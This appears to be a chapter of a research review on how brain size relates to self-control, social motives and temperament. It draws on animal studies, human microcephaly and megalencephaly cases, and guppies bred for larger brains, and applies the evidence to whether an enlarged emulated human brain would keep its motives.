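In *The evolution of self-control*, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, of which 23 were primates, six were other mammals and seven were birds. Each animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The researchers then switched to a transparent tube, so that the animal could see the food, and gave it ten trials. An animal failed a trial if it touched the front of the tube before going round to an end. To succeed, it had to resist reaching straight for the food and use what it had already learned.

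In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly found food under one of three containers. The experimenter then moved the food to another container as the animal watched. An animal that still searched the first container had presumably failed to suppress a habit.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of performance. Brain size relative to body size had no significant effect across all the species, but it predicted performance among primates, though less strongly than absolute size. Group size was not a strong predictor either. Great apes did best on the transparent tube, scoring from 94% (gorillas) to 100% (chimpanzees), while rhesus macaques scored 80%.

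Part of the A-not-B evidence is poor. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) point out in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* that each animal had only one scored trial and that nine species did not take the task. The researchers who ran the task also seem to have counted a search under the middle container as a lapse of self-control, although the animals had never found food there and so had no habit to suppress. The correlation with brain size does hold for the tube task alone.

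Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube task to three species from the crow family that MacLean's team had not tested. Ravens got every trial right, jackdaws 97% and New Caledonian crows 92%. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's, and a gorilla's is 94 times the size of a jackdaw's. So brain volume is a bad guide to this ability across very different kinds of animal. But among birds, as among primates, species with larger brains did better.

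### Neurons instead of volume

One possible reason for the crows' success is that birds pack neurons far more densely than mammals do. Herculano-Houzel's *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!* cites her 2017 analysis, which found that the number of neurons in the cortex predicts cognitive performance across species better than brain size does. Crows and large parrots have about as many neurons in the pallium, the bird equivalent of the cortex, as macaques do.

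Neuron counts might also explain why elephants did badly in MacLean's study despite having larger brains than any ape. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex alone. Herculano-Houzel suggests in Nautilus' *The paradox of the elephant brain* that elephants may not have enough neurons in the prefrontal cortex for tasks like those in MacLean's study.

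Parrots did not fit the pattern. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) tested 38 parrots from four species, expecting them to match crows because the two groups have similar numbers of neurons. The parrots succeeded in only 45% of trials. Some of the failures looked like exploration, since the birds touched the tube well away from the food. Ignoring those touches raised the average to 57%, still far below the crows' 96%.

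The parrots also improved over the ten trials, as did four of the bird species in MacLean's study, so the score may partly reflect how well an animal understands transparent objects. Small-brained animals can also do well. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that cats matched the apes and that the size of the apparatus affected their scores. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* describes another example of a small-brained animal doing well.

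Researchers also disagree about whether these tasks measure self-control. Beran's *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) argues that MacLean's team measured one form of inhibition, whereas self-control usually means giving up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, reanalyzed published data and found that scores on different "inhibition" tasks often did not correlate. Scores on A-not-B and waiting tasks were associated with group size and distance traveled each day, while scores on the tube task were associated more strongly with diet. Some of these analyses included only six or seven species, and Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for shared ancestry, so the groupings are tentative.

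Dunbar and Shultz accept that the more demanding kind of self-control increases with brain size among primates. Primates are the most relevant comparison for an enlarged human brain, but even among them size isn't decisive, since chimpanzees were more willing than people to wait for food in Rosati's experiment.

### Helping and self-control compared

Among primates, then, brain size goes with an ability to hold back, while unprompted helping goes with how a species raises its young. The two studies used different species and tasks, so the contrast between them is not a controlled one. Three kinds of crow have taken both tests, though mostly as different individuals:

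| Species | Braincase volume | Success on the transparent tube | Trials in which the group delivered food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 100% | 21% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 cm³ | 92% | 70% and 0% (two groups) |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 cm³ | 97% | 33% |

All three species were excellent at restraining themselves, but they varied widely in how much they fed their companions. This shows that strong self-control doesn't guarantee generosity, though three species are too few to establish a rule.

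This counts against a simple version of the idea that larger brains bring different motives, at least for the motive that seems to separate humans most clearly from other apes. Nobody has run a comparison this broad for other motives, such as curiosity or the desire for status, and brain size could matter more for those.

### Unchanged drives under stronger control

Greater self-control can change behavior a great deal without changing what an animal wants. Suppose a monkey can have four grapes now or six in two minutes, and that a reward loses a fixed fraction d of its value for each minute of waiting. The six grapes are then worth

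6 × (1 − d)²

grapes now. If d is 10%, they are worth 4.9, and the monkey waits. If d is 30%, they are worth 2.9, and it takes the four. The choice flips at a rate of about 18%. Both monkeys like grapes equally, and both would take six over four if the two offers came at the same moment.

The same arithmetic applies when the rewards satisfy different motives. A man whose friend has insulted him may want both to hit back and to keep the friend. Suppose hitting back is worth 4 to him immediately and the friendship is worth 6 a little later. He hits back if he has the higher discount rate and keeps his temper if he has the lower one. If his rate fell from the higher to the lower, an observer might conclude that he had become kinder, although his anger and affection would be as strong as before.

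By the definition used here, a lower discount rate is not a change in motive, because the monkey seeks grapes for their own sake but does not seek earliness for its own sake. The boundary is not sharp, though, and one could argue that impatience is itself a kind of motive. Someone who cares about a person's conduct may not care whether a change counts as a change in motive.

Animals also fail by reaching straight for food when they already know a better way to get it. *The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens* found that young ravens could get around opaque barriers but still struggled with otherwise identical transparent ones. They knew the route, but the sight of the food drew them straight toward it. As they matured, they began to take the detour, and nothing suggests that they wanted the food any less.

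Dunbar and Shultz describe something similar in field experiments, where more was at stake. Male hamadryas baboons did not challenge a rival for his female if she seemed attached to him, even when they knew they could beat him. These males presumably still wanted the female, but other considerations outweighed that desire.

If a larger brain strengthens this kind of control, an enlarged animal or emulation could keep all its drives and still act quite differently, because different drives would prevail. It would not necessarily be gentler. Someone with a grudge and little self-control may shout and then drop the matter, while a very patient person with the same grudge can wait years for a good opportunity to retaliate.

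Researchers can partly separate changes in patience from changes in motives by delivering the smaller and larger rewards after the same delay. An animal then doesn't need patience to choose the larger reward, so any remaining difference between large-brained and small-brained animals is more likely to reflect what they want.

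## People whose brains are as small as an ape's

Species with different brain sizes also differ in thousands of genes and in how they grow up, and no statistical correction fully removes the effects of those differences. Primary microcephaly, a group of rare conditions in which the brain grows too little before birth, comes closer to changing size alone. People with the hereditary form have a human genome, usually with a fault in one gene, and grow up in human families. If human motives depend on a large brain, people with very small brains should lack some of them.

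### Causes and brain volumes

Doctors diagnose microcephaly from head circumference. *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly due to ASPM mutations* (Létard, Drunat and colleagues, 2018) defines the hereditary form as a head circumference at least 2 standard deviations below average at birth and at least 3 below after six months of age. This form affects between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 250,000 babies. A child usually has to inherit a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent, so it is more common where relatives often marry.

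Mutations in at least 30 genes can cause primary microcephaly, most often mutations in ASPM. The ASPM protein works at the ends of the spindle, the structure that pulls chromosomes apart when a cell divides, and helps progenitor cells in the fetal brain keep producing more progenitors. Without this protein, progenitors stop multiplying too early. Faults in MCPH1, which helps to time cell division, also reduce the supply of progenitors. These mutations have roughly the opposite effect to the human-specific genes that add neurons. The simplified formula for neuron number implies that losing about 1.6 rounds of progenitor division would leave a person with roughly as many neurons as a chimpanzee.

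Most people with primary microcephaly still have larger brains than chimpanzees. Létard and colleagues report that ASPM mutations reduce brain volume by 50% on average, which would leave about 620 cubic centimeters. The second most common cause of primary microcephaly is a fault in the gene WDR62. *Neurological outcome in WDR62 primary microcephaly* (Ruaud, Drunat and colleagues, 2021) describes 17 people with this fault, whose head sizes averaged 4 standard deviations below normal.

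Head circumference gives a rough estimate of brain volume. If the average adult head measures 55 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and volume rises with the cube of circumference c, then

V ≈ 1,240 × (c/55)³ cubic centimeters.

*Genetic Primary Microcephalies* (Farcy, Hachour and colleagues, 2023) gives a head circumference of 39 to 42 centimeters for adults with Seckel syndrome, which also limits height to about 120 centimeters.

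| | Brain volume |
|---|---|
| Typical human | 1,240 cm³ |
| Adult with a head 4 standard deviations below average | about 880 cm³ |
| ASPM microcephaly, average | about 620 cm³ |
| Adults with Seckel syndrome | about 440 to 550 cm³ |
| Chimpanzee | 375 cm³ (skull volumes range from 307 to 461) |
| Bonobo | 346 cm³ |

The estimates from head size are probably a little high, because skull and scalp take up a larger share of a small head. By this formula, a human brain comes within the chimpanzee range when head circumference is about 40 centimeters, some 10 standard deviations below average. Some adults with ASPM mutations have heads that small, but many do not.

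### Vogt, Holloway and Jerison

In 1867 Carl Vogt, a zoologist in Geneva, published a study of people with microcephaly in which he called them "ape-men". He thought their brains had reverted to the form of an ancestor shared with apes. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow objected that microcephaly was a disorder, and he was right. The mutations break a gene rather than restore an ancestral version of it. Of the 210 ASPM variants that Farcy and colleagues count, 207 stop the gene from working properly, whereas a healthy chimpanzee has a working copy. A chimpanzee's brain also develops normally for its species, and its proportions differ from those of a human brain that did not grow to full size. Vogt's label was mistaken and degrading, since people with microcephaly are as human as anyone else.

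A century later, the American anthropologist Ralph Holloway drew nearly the opposite lesson from the condition. The Leakey Foundation's *Ralph Holloway Publication List* (2025) includes two papers from 1966 in which he criticized skull volume as a measure of brain evolution and looked for better measures. He pointed out that some people with brains no larger than a gorilla's learned to speak, which no gorilla has done. If so, volume alone can't explain language, and human brains must be organized differently.

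The psychologist Harry Jerison put more weight on size, which he regarded as a good overall measure of a brain's capacity to process information. He is best known for the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with that of an average mammal of the same body weight:

EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3)),

where E is brain mass and P is body mass, both in grams. Taking a cubic centimeter of brain as a gram, a 60-kilogram person with a typical brain has an EQ of about 6.7, and a 45-kilogram chimpanzee has one of about 2.5. A 60-kilogram person with a 450-gram brain would score about 2.4. Allowing for body size therefore doesn't explain why such a person might talk when a chimpanzee can't. *The Human Brain Evolving*, a book in Holloway's honor, warns that researchers often treat EQ as if it were IQ, although its meaning for behavior is unclear.

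Brain size still matters for ability. Farcy and colleagues report an average IQ of 57.5 in 40 people with ASPM mutations, ranging from 40 to 82. But someone with an IQ of 57 usually understands and uses far more language than any ape. Holloway's argument is therefore strong about abilities, but it doesn't establish whether a very small human brain also produces human motives.

### Measured behavior and doctors' impressions

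Researchers have rarely tested people with microcephaly in detail. Létard and colleagues reviewed 685 people with ASPM mutations. Psychologists had formally assessed fewer than 6% of those described in earlier papers, and the assessments covered intelligence and development, not motives.

Ruaud and colleagues came closest to measuring social behavior systematically. They used the Vineland scales, on which parents report what their child does in everyday life, and obtained usable answers for seven people. They divided each person's developmental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. The scores averaged 54 for daily living, 47 for socialization, and 38 for both communication and movement. A ten-year-old with these scores would get along with people about as well as a typical child of four years and eight months, and would communicate like a child not yet four.

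The difference between the socialization and communication scores was not statistically significant. The scale also measures social skill more than social interest, so a child who loves company but can't follow the rules of a game may get a low score. Most of these people also had brains well above the ape size range.

Language has been easier to record. Ruaud and colleagues reviewed earlier cases and found that 44 of 59 people with WDR62 mutations could talk in simple sentences. In their own group, 11 of 17 could, and two had no speech at age 16. Language usually comes late. Létard and colleagues followed children with ASPM mutations, and only 17% could make full sentences at age three.

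Most of the evidence on temperament and attachment consists of doctors' impressions. Farcy and colleagues describe people with WDR62 mutations and mild or moderate intellectual disability as having adequate social interactions. In 2000, Pattison and colleagues studied some of the first families with ASPM mutations and found the teenagers cheerful, affable and cooperative. Mutations in PCNT cause a form of dwarfism with a very small head, and Judith Hall and colleagues (2004) listed a pleasant, outgoing personality among its typical features. *Microcephaly, Short Stature, Intellectual Disability, Speech Absence and Cataract* describes a ten-year-old girl who couldn't speak but recognized her parents and smiled.

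These descriptions agree fairly well, even though they come from different conditions. But a doctor may see a patient for only an hour, with the family in the room, and the reports don't include how many other children the same doctor would call cheerful. Autism would be a more objective sign of altered social interest. *Diagnostic yield and novel candidate genes for neurodevelopmental disorders by exome sequencing* found autism in 6 of 103 children with various kinds of microcephaly, but their median age was 15 months, when few autistic children have been diagnosed.

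Létard and colleagues did observe hyperactivity, impulsiveness or aggression in 16 of their 47 new patients. Young children with the condition may hit or bite when they lack the words to say what they want, and hyperactivity and impulsiveness tend to fade after about age 12. This looks more like frustration and weak self-control than hostility. Weak self-control would fit the pattern among primates, where species with smaller brains tend to have less of it, though many children with intellectual disabilities from other causes behave the same way.

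### Which human motives survive

Apes play, seek company and, like the Kelloggs' chimpanzee Gua, grow attached to those who raise them, so smiling at one's parents does not distinguish humans from apes. To show that distinctively human motives survive in a very small brain, researchers would need evidence of motives such as fairness, concern for one's reputation or the wish to tell other people things.

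Speech is the most promising evidence of this kind. Apes taught to use signs or symbols use them overwhelmingly to ask for things, whereas young children also talk to share what they have noticed. If people with microcephaly talk about a dog they saw that morning, with nothing to gain by it, they have a motive that apes seem mostly to lack. The clinical studies record whether and how well a person speaks, but little about why.

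Researchers could test some of these motives without relying on speech. Warneken and Tomasello's dropped-marker experiment, in which 18-month-olds handed back what a man had dropped, requires only a little understanding and the ability to pick something up, so many people with microcephaly could take part. There seem to be no published results from such a test with them, though it would be better evidence about motives than another IQ score.

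If the doctors' impressions are right and human social motives survive, a large brain is not needed to sustain them. This would count against the idea that people have human motives because the neurons in their large cortex outnumber those in the older structures beneath it. Halving a person's cortical neurons and leaving the older structures unchanged would reduce that ratio from 23.7 to about 12, below the rough estimate of 17 to 20 for chimpanzees. If the idea were correct, such a person's motives should be less typically human than a chimpanzee's, and nothing in the clinical reports suggests this. The calculation assumes that neurons are lost in proportion to volume, which may be wrong.

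### An uneven and variable reduction

ASPM microcephaly reduces some parts of the brain much more than others. Passemard, Verloes and colleagues (2016), in *Abnormal spindle-like microcephaly-associated (ASPM) mutations strongly disrupt neocortical structure*, scanned seven people with ASPM mutations and 39 healthy people of similar ages. In the patients, nearly every cortical region had half the normal volume and surface area or less, but the hippocampus and the regions around it were much less reduced, and memory was normal. According to Farcy and colleagues, the brainstem, cerebellum and basal ganglia, which include the striatum, are also better preserved than the cortex.

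In Byrnes's terms, most of the loss is in the learning subsystem, and at least the brainstem part of the steering subsystem is relatively spared. The condition is therefore more like shrinking only the cortex than shrinking the whole brain uniformly. If innate drives depend mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem, we would expect them to survive. But their survival would not show what happens to them when those structures change size too.

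Shrinkage is also uneven within the cortex. In mice without a working Aspm gene, progenitor cells make fewer neurons for the upper layers and more for the lower ones, which supply most of the cortex's output to older structures. If the same happens in people, the cortex may keep more influence over those structures than its volume suggests. People with small brains would then be a weaker test of whether this influence shapes motives than their brain size implies.

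The mutations can do more than reduce brain size. Frontiers Journals' *Primate ASPM knockout causes severe microcephaly and oligodendrocyte loss in the brain* (2025) reports that monkeys without the ASPM gene also lost oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibers. According to Farcy and colleagues, the two sides of the hypothalamus may fail to separate properly in people with mutations in another gene, CDK5RAP2. Any unusual motive in those people could come from the altered hypothalamus rather than from the brain's small size.

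Severity varies enormously. *Normal early development in siblings with novel compound heterozygous variants in ASPM* describes two siblings with normal intelligence, while *Large Phenotypic Variation of Individuals from a Family* found large differences among relatives with the same ASPM mutation, in line with how abnormal their brains were. At the other extreme, people with mutations in the gene PLK4 have heads averaging 11.7 standard deviations below normal, and most can't speak or sit without help. A person with such severe disabilities might badly want to comfort someone and have no way to show it. Motives are therefore often hardest to observe in the people whose brains are most clearly ape-sized, and the best-documented social lives tend to be those of people with considerably larger brains.

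Growing up with a small brain also differs from having an adult brain suddenly change size. A child with microcephaly forms neural connections, habits and attachments over many years with the neurons they have. An adult emulation would already have these when engineers added neurons, and the new neurons could disturb them. Affection for family might therefore develop in a person with half the usual cortex and still change in an emulation whose cortex was doubled.

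### Megalencephaly

Some people have the opposite condition, megalencephaly. *A combination of genetic and biochemical analyses* defines it as overgrowth of brain tissue with a head size more than 2 standard deviations above average. A large head alone isn't enough for the diagnosis, because extra fluid or bleeding can also enlarge the head.

Megalencephaly often comes with autism, intellectual disability or seizures, according to *Fetal Brain Development*. Autism affects social behavior, but its link with megalencephaly doesn't show that enlarging a human brain changes its social motives, because the diseases that enlarge the brain also change it in other ways. Many result from overactivity in the PI3K-AKT-mTOR pathway, a chain of chemical signals that helps control how cells grow, multiply and use energy. *Diagnostic Approach to Macrocephaly in Children* explains that too much activity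 makes cells overgrow and migrate to the wrong places. The brain may be larger partly because its cells are larger, and sometimes only one hemisphere is affected.

The overactive signals can also cause symptoms directly. *Mouse models of human PIK3CA-related brain overgrowth have acutely treatable epilepsy* found that a drug that blocks the pathway quickly reduced seizures in mice with these mutations, although their brains remained misshapen. The seizures therefore depended on the continuing signals and not just on the brain's size or structure. Such signals may also cause some of the social symptoms in people. An engineer who added healthy neurons to an emulation would not have to reproduce the faulty signals or the misplaced cells.

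Healthy people with large heads are a better comparison. *Fetal Brain Development* reports that a large head found before birth usually runs in the family and is harmless. By the same rough formula, an adult head 2 standard deviations above average, at 58 centimeters, would hold a brain about 17% larger than average. People with such heads are not known to want different things from everyone else, but 17% is small compared with the threefold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees.

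## Guppies bred for larger brains

Disease complicates the evidence from people with unusually small or large brains, so healthy animals bred for larger brains would be a better test. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues in Sweden bred guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad, in this way and published their first results in 2013. Their work is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on brain enlargement.

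### Selection and its effect on the brain

Researchers can weigh a guppy's brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure. The researchers compared each parent's brain weight with the weight expected for a fish of its length, then added the two parents' differences. Offspring of the pairs with the highest totals founded a large-brained line, and those of the pairs with the lowest totals founded a small-brained line. The team did this separately with three groups of 75 pairs, which produced three lines of each kind. They repeated the selection in every later generation.

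After two generations of selection, brains in the large-brained lines were heavier for the fish's size than brains in the small-brained lines, by about 9% in females and 8% in males. By the fifth generation, the difference in females was 15.4%. If both kinds of line had moved equally far from the starting population by then, the large-brained females' brains were only about 7% heavier for their size than those of the starting population.

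Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues counted neurons in fifth-generation females using the isotropic fractionator (*Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons*, 2019). The average brain had 4.3 million neurons, and large-brained fish had 11.9% more than small-brained ones, at about the same density. Kotrschal and colleagues measured 11 brain regions with X-ray scans and found that each took up the same share of a large brain as of a small one, apart from minor variation between the sexes (*Evolution of brain region volumes during artificial selection for relative brain size*, 2017). The guppies' brain enlargement was much closer to uniform than any in primate evolution.

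There may be one exception. Marhounová and colleagues also counted neurons region by region in 20 of the brains. The large-brained fish tended to have more neurons in every region except the brainstem, which the researchers had dissected together with the area that contains the hypothalamus. The researchers had too few brains for a statistical test. If the difference is real, the steering subsystem gained fewer neurons than the rest of the brain, although it grew in volume.

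### Learning and its costs

The larger brains seem to have improved learning. Large-brained females did better on a numerical learning test, and Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn the route through a maze to a female. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged the numerical result as evidence that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports that brain size made no difference to strategy among 96 females that had to keep relearning which choice earned food.

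Large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young. *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size* (Fong, Rogell and colleagues, 2021) lists a shorter natural lifespan among the drawbacks. These side effects make temperament harder to interpret, because a fish with a smaller gut may behave differently around food regardless of its brain.

### Behavior in an unfamiliar tank

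In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) tested whether the lines differed in temperament. They put 72 guppies one at a time into a bare white dish and filmed each for 15 minutes. A frightened guppy races around the wall, while a calmer one swims slowly and turns often. Large-brained fish of both sexes slowed down and began to wander sooner. Large-brained females also ventured into the exposed center more, but males did not. The lines swam equally well, so physical fitness doesn't explain the difference.

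The evidence for these differences is weaker than their p-values (below 0.0001) suggest. The analysis used almost 3,000 twenty-second intervals, but these came from only 72 fish in six lines, and intervals from the same fish are far from independent.

The researchers also measured cortisol, a stress hormone. Undisturbed fish from the large-brained and small-brained lines had similar levels. After half an hour in a small, brightly lit beaker, the large-brained fish had less cortisol than the small-brained ones (p = 0.02).

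In a third test, the fish got a new food, a sinking pellet that they had to nibble. In the fitted model, a typical small-brained female would eat it on about 90% of days and a large-brained female on 78%. For males, the figures are 42% and 22%. Sex made much more difference than brain size.

Kotrschal and colleagues conclude that brain size drives personality, but they suggest it does so through ability. A fish with a larger brain may calm down sooner because it needs less time to assess a new place or is better at responding to threats. If so, it may dislike danger as much as a smaller-brained fish does and simply recognize sooner that the dish is safe. Mice with the human gene ARHGAP11B also lingered in the open center of an arena. This similarity between two very different animals, one bred for a larger brain and the other genetically engineered, makes it somewhat more likely that size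 itself is the cause.

The food result fits less well. The researchers think large-brained fish had formed a stronger feeding routine and were slower to break it. The fish could also have been less hungry or warier of strange food, and the test can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Responses to predators

A guppy will often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which gives the guppy information but puts it in danger. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015) tested 336 guppies, alone or in groups of two or four, with a fishing lure painted to look like a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies. In the fitted model, large-brained females made fewer than half as many inspections as small-brained females, and each inspection was about a third shorter. Males showed no effect of brain size. When the researchers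 put a coffee mug in the tank instead, the large-brained and small-brained lines behaved alike.

If larger brains made females bolder in general, the large-brained females should have approached the predator more. A fish that was just as afraid but better at judging danger might relax in an empty dish but keep its distance from a predator. It might also notice that a motionless lure was harmless. In groups of four, large-brained females did become less cautious after a while, and came close to the lure more often than small-brained ones. Van der Bijl and colleagues also attribute the results mainly to perception and decision-making, though they did not test either directly.

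Larger brains seem to have helped female guppies survive predators. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put large-brained and small-brained guppies into six artificial streams with live pike cichlids (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*). Over five months, large-brained females had 13.5% higher survival than small-brained females, but brain size had no detectable effect on male survival.

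Herczeg and colleagues (2018), in *Brain size predicts behavioural plasticity in guppies*, kept fish alone in empty tanks for 20 days and showed them a predator each day. Over that time, only the large-brained lines became more active, but both the large- and small-brained lines took fewer risks. The researchers describe the large-brained fish as more flexible, as van der Bijl's team did, whereas the 2014 paper describes them as less flexible because they were slow to accept new food. Both descriptions could be right about particular behaviors, but neither seems to capture a general effect of brain size on temperament.

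### Courtship and fighting

Mating and fighting are closer to motives that might matter in people. In *Brain size affects responsiveness in mating behavior to variation in predation pressure*, Corral-López and colleagues (2019) found that small-brained males courted more intensively and were more aggressive than large-brained males. Females responded to both kinds of male in the same way. Large-brained females were more willing to mate when the threat from predators was low, but small-brained females did not adjust to the threat.

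In *Revisiting the social brain hypothesis*, van der Bijl, Buechel and colleagues staged contests between pairs of males. One male established dominance much earlier when the loser had a large brain, and the winner's brain size made no difference. The researchers conclude that large-brained males are better at recognizing when they are going to lose, but a male that cared less about winning would also give up sooner. A weaker drive to compete for mates could explain why large-brained males courted less, fought less and conceded earlier, while better judgment easily explains only why they conceded earlier. These results are the best evidence from the guppies for a change in motive, though nobody measured how much the males wanted to mate or win.

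Experiments on mate choice sometimes separate preference from perception. Corral-López, Kotrschal and Kolm, in *Selection for relative brain size affects context-dependent male preference*, found that selection had changed males' preference for larger females in some situations but not their ability to tell sizes apart. The males therefore differed in how they used information about size. Neuroscience News' *Small Brained Female Guppies Are Not Drawn to Attractive Males* (2018) reports that small-brained females lacked the usual preference for attractive males. Poor vision is an unlikely reason, because the lines have equally sharp eyesight, but the small-brained females may have been unable to tell which males were more attractive.

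### Size or linked genes

Selection on brain size can change behavior without the larger brain being the cause. The selection may also have made other genes more common, some of which might affect hormones or metabolism directly. The three replicates help with one version of this problem, because a gene for boldness that became common by accident in one large-brained line would be unlikely to do so in the other two.

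Three replicates are not many, though. Suppose brain size has no effect and each large-brained line is equally likely to end up bolder or shyer than its small-brained counterpart. The chance that all three differ in the same direction is

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4.

With six replicates it would be about 3%. New papers on these guppies are also not independent checks, because the researchers reused the same six lines, and an accident of breeding in those lines could influence many experiments.

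More replicates would not solve the problem of a gene with two effects. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* attributes the difference in brain size to the activity of a single gene, which is also involved in blood vessel growth. If a gene that enlarges the brain also dampens the stress response, selection for brain size will produce calmer fish in every replicate. Genes that sit close together on a chromosome can cause the same problem, because all the lines descend from the same stock. Selection evidently changed more than the brain, since males' sexual traits shifted along with brain size, and it is hard to see how extra neurons would have caused that shift.

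Cortisol could be part of such a package. But van der Bijl's team point out that lower stress should have made large-brained females avoid the predator less, whereas these females inspected it less. A weaker hormonal stress response therefore can't explain all the differences in behavior.

Further breeding could narrow down why the large-brained fish are calmer. If researchers crossed large-brained fish with small-brained ones and then bred the offspring together, the grandchildren would inherit the genes in new combinations. Any genes for calmness that had spread in the large-brained line by chance would often separate from the genes for brain size. If the larger-brained grandchildren were still calmer, the cause would be brain size itself or a gene that affects both traits. To tell which, researchers would need to enlarge the brain through different genes and see whether the fish again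 became calmer.

### Breeding for one region, and for schooling

The Swedish group has also bred guppies for the relative size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain. The telencephalon is important for learning and decisions in fish, so this is roughly equivalent to enlarging only the cortex. After five generations, the lines differed by about 10% in telencephalon volume.

Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2024), in *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy*, filmed 120 groups of eight fish in an open arena. Groups with larger telencephalons swam no closer together, no faster and no better aligned than the others. They also kept the same distance from the center, a rough measure of boldness. Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals selected for*, then put the groups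 into a Y-shaped maze with a model predator in one arm. In the large-telencephalon lines, most of a group reached the safe arm after 50 seconds on average, compared with 75 seconds in the other lines. The groups were equally accurate and left the starting area equally quickly.

Extra telencephalon thus seems to have sped up a decision without making the fish more sociable or bolder. The faster groups may have been more afraid of the predator, but the equal starting times give no sign of that. Females from the whole-brain lines were bolder, which tentatively suggests that their boldness came from another part of the brain or from linked genes. The comparison is uncertain because the whole-brain fish swam alone, while these fish swam in groups of eight, which can hide differences in fear.

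In another experiment, researchers bred female guppies for how well they coordinated their swimming with others, rather than for brain size, and then measured their brains. *Evolution of schooling drives changes in neuroanatomy and motion characteristics across predation* reports that brain size relative to the body did not change. The thalamus became about 7% larger relative to the rest of the brain and part of the optic tectum, which processes vision, about 4% larger, while the medulla, in the brainstem, was 8% larger in the unselected fish. A change in the brain's proportions without a change in its relative size is what one would expect if evolution usually changes social behavior by reorganizing circuits, although better coordination may reflect sharper perception as much as a stronger wish for company.

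### From guppies to people

The enlargement was small, closer to the difference between an average person and a healthy person with a large head than to the threefold difference between apes and humans. Tripling brain size would take nearly eight successive increases of 15%. Effects too weak to detect in these fish could add up over that many increases, or a new effect could appear only in much larger brains.

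A human brain also has about 20,000 times as many neurons as a guppy's, and a guppy has no layered cortex. In *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic that she was wary of assuming that even the drawbacks of a large brain apply beyond guppies, and wanted similar experiments in mammals such as mice. Findings about temperament are likely to be at least as hard to generalize, since even male and female guppies from the same lines often responded differently.

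Boldness and calm under stress are also very different from the motives that separate people from apes. A guppy's willingness to swim into the middle of a dish is weak evidence about whether an enlarged human mind would still keep a promise it could gain by breaking.

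## What enlarging an emulated human brain would change

Nobody has doubled the number of neurons in an adult brain, so predictions about an enlarged emulation rest partly on theory. In the most reassuring theory, drives and the capacity to learn come from different parts of the brain, and extra neurons add only to the capacity to learn.

### The case for preservation

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) argue for this division using recent atlases of the mouse brain. Several research groups made the atlases by measuring which genes were active in individual cells and sorting the cells into types. They found thousands of types, with the greatest variety of neurons in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types, although the cortex and cerebellum have the most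 neurons.

Chen and Macosko attribute the pattern to what each part of the brain does. A cortical circuit can learn to recognize faces or follow music, depending on its input, so evolution can add capacity by making more copies of it. Innate behavior needs specialized machinery. To swallow, for instance, the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing, and an animal can't safely learn this by trial and error. Each task like this tends to need its own cell types, and Chen and Macosko think the same is true of drives.

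They describe the difference with a power law,

T = c·N^b,

where T is the number of cell types, N is the number of neurons and c is a constant. The exponent b is well below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. With exponents of 0.1 and 1.1, assumed purely for illustration, twice as many neurons would go with 7% more types in the learning subsystem and 114% more in the steering subsystem.

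An engineer who doubled every population of neurons in an emulated brain would add no new types of neuron. On this view, the extra cortical neurons would let the emulation learn more. The extra neurons in the hypothalamus would be spare copies of the ones that already make the emulation hungry or affectionate, so they would not give it a new drive.

Stimulation experiments support the idea that drives depend on these deep structures. In rodents, researchers can produce thirst, itch or nausea by stimulating particular groups of cells. Chen and Macosko also cite patients who felt despair or shame, or became extremely generous, when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. They conclude that the steering subsystem supplies compassion and curiosity as well as hunger. But stimulation spreads to connected regions, so a feeling produced by stimulating the hypothalamus may also depend on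 the cortex.

*Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that the cortex affects behavior only indirectly, through fibers that run to older movement centers. An enlarged cortex would still have to act through these centers. This gives only limited reassurance that motives would be preserved, because the circuits that make walking possible don't determine where a person wants to go.

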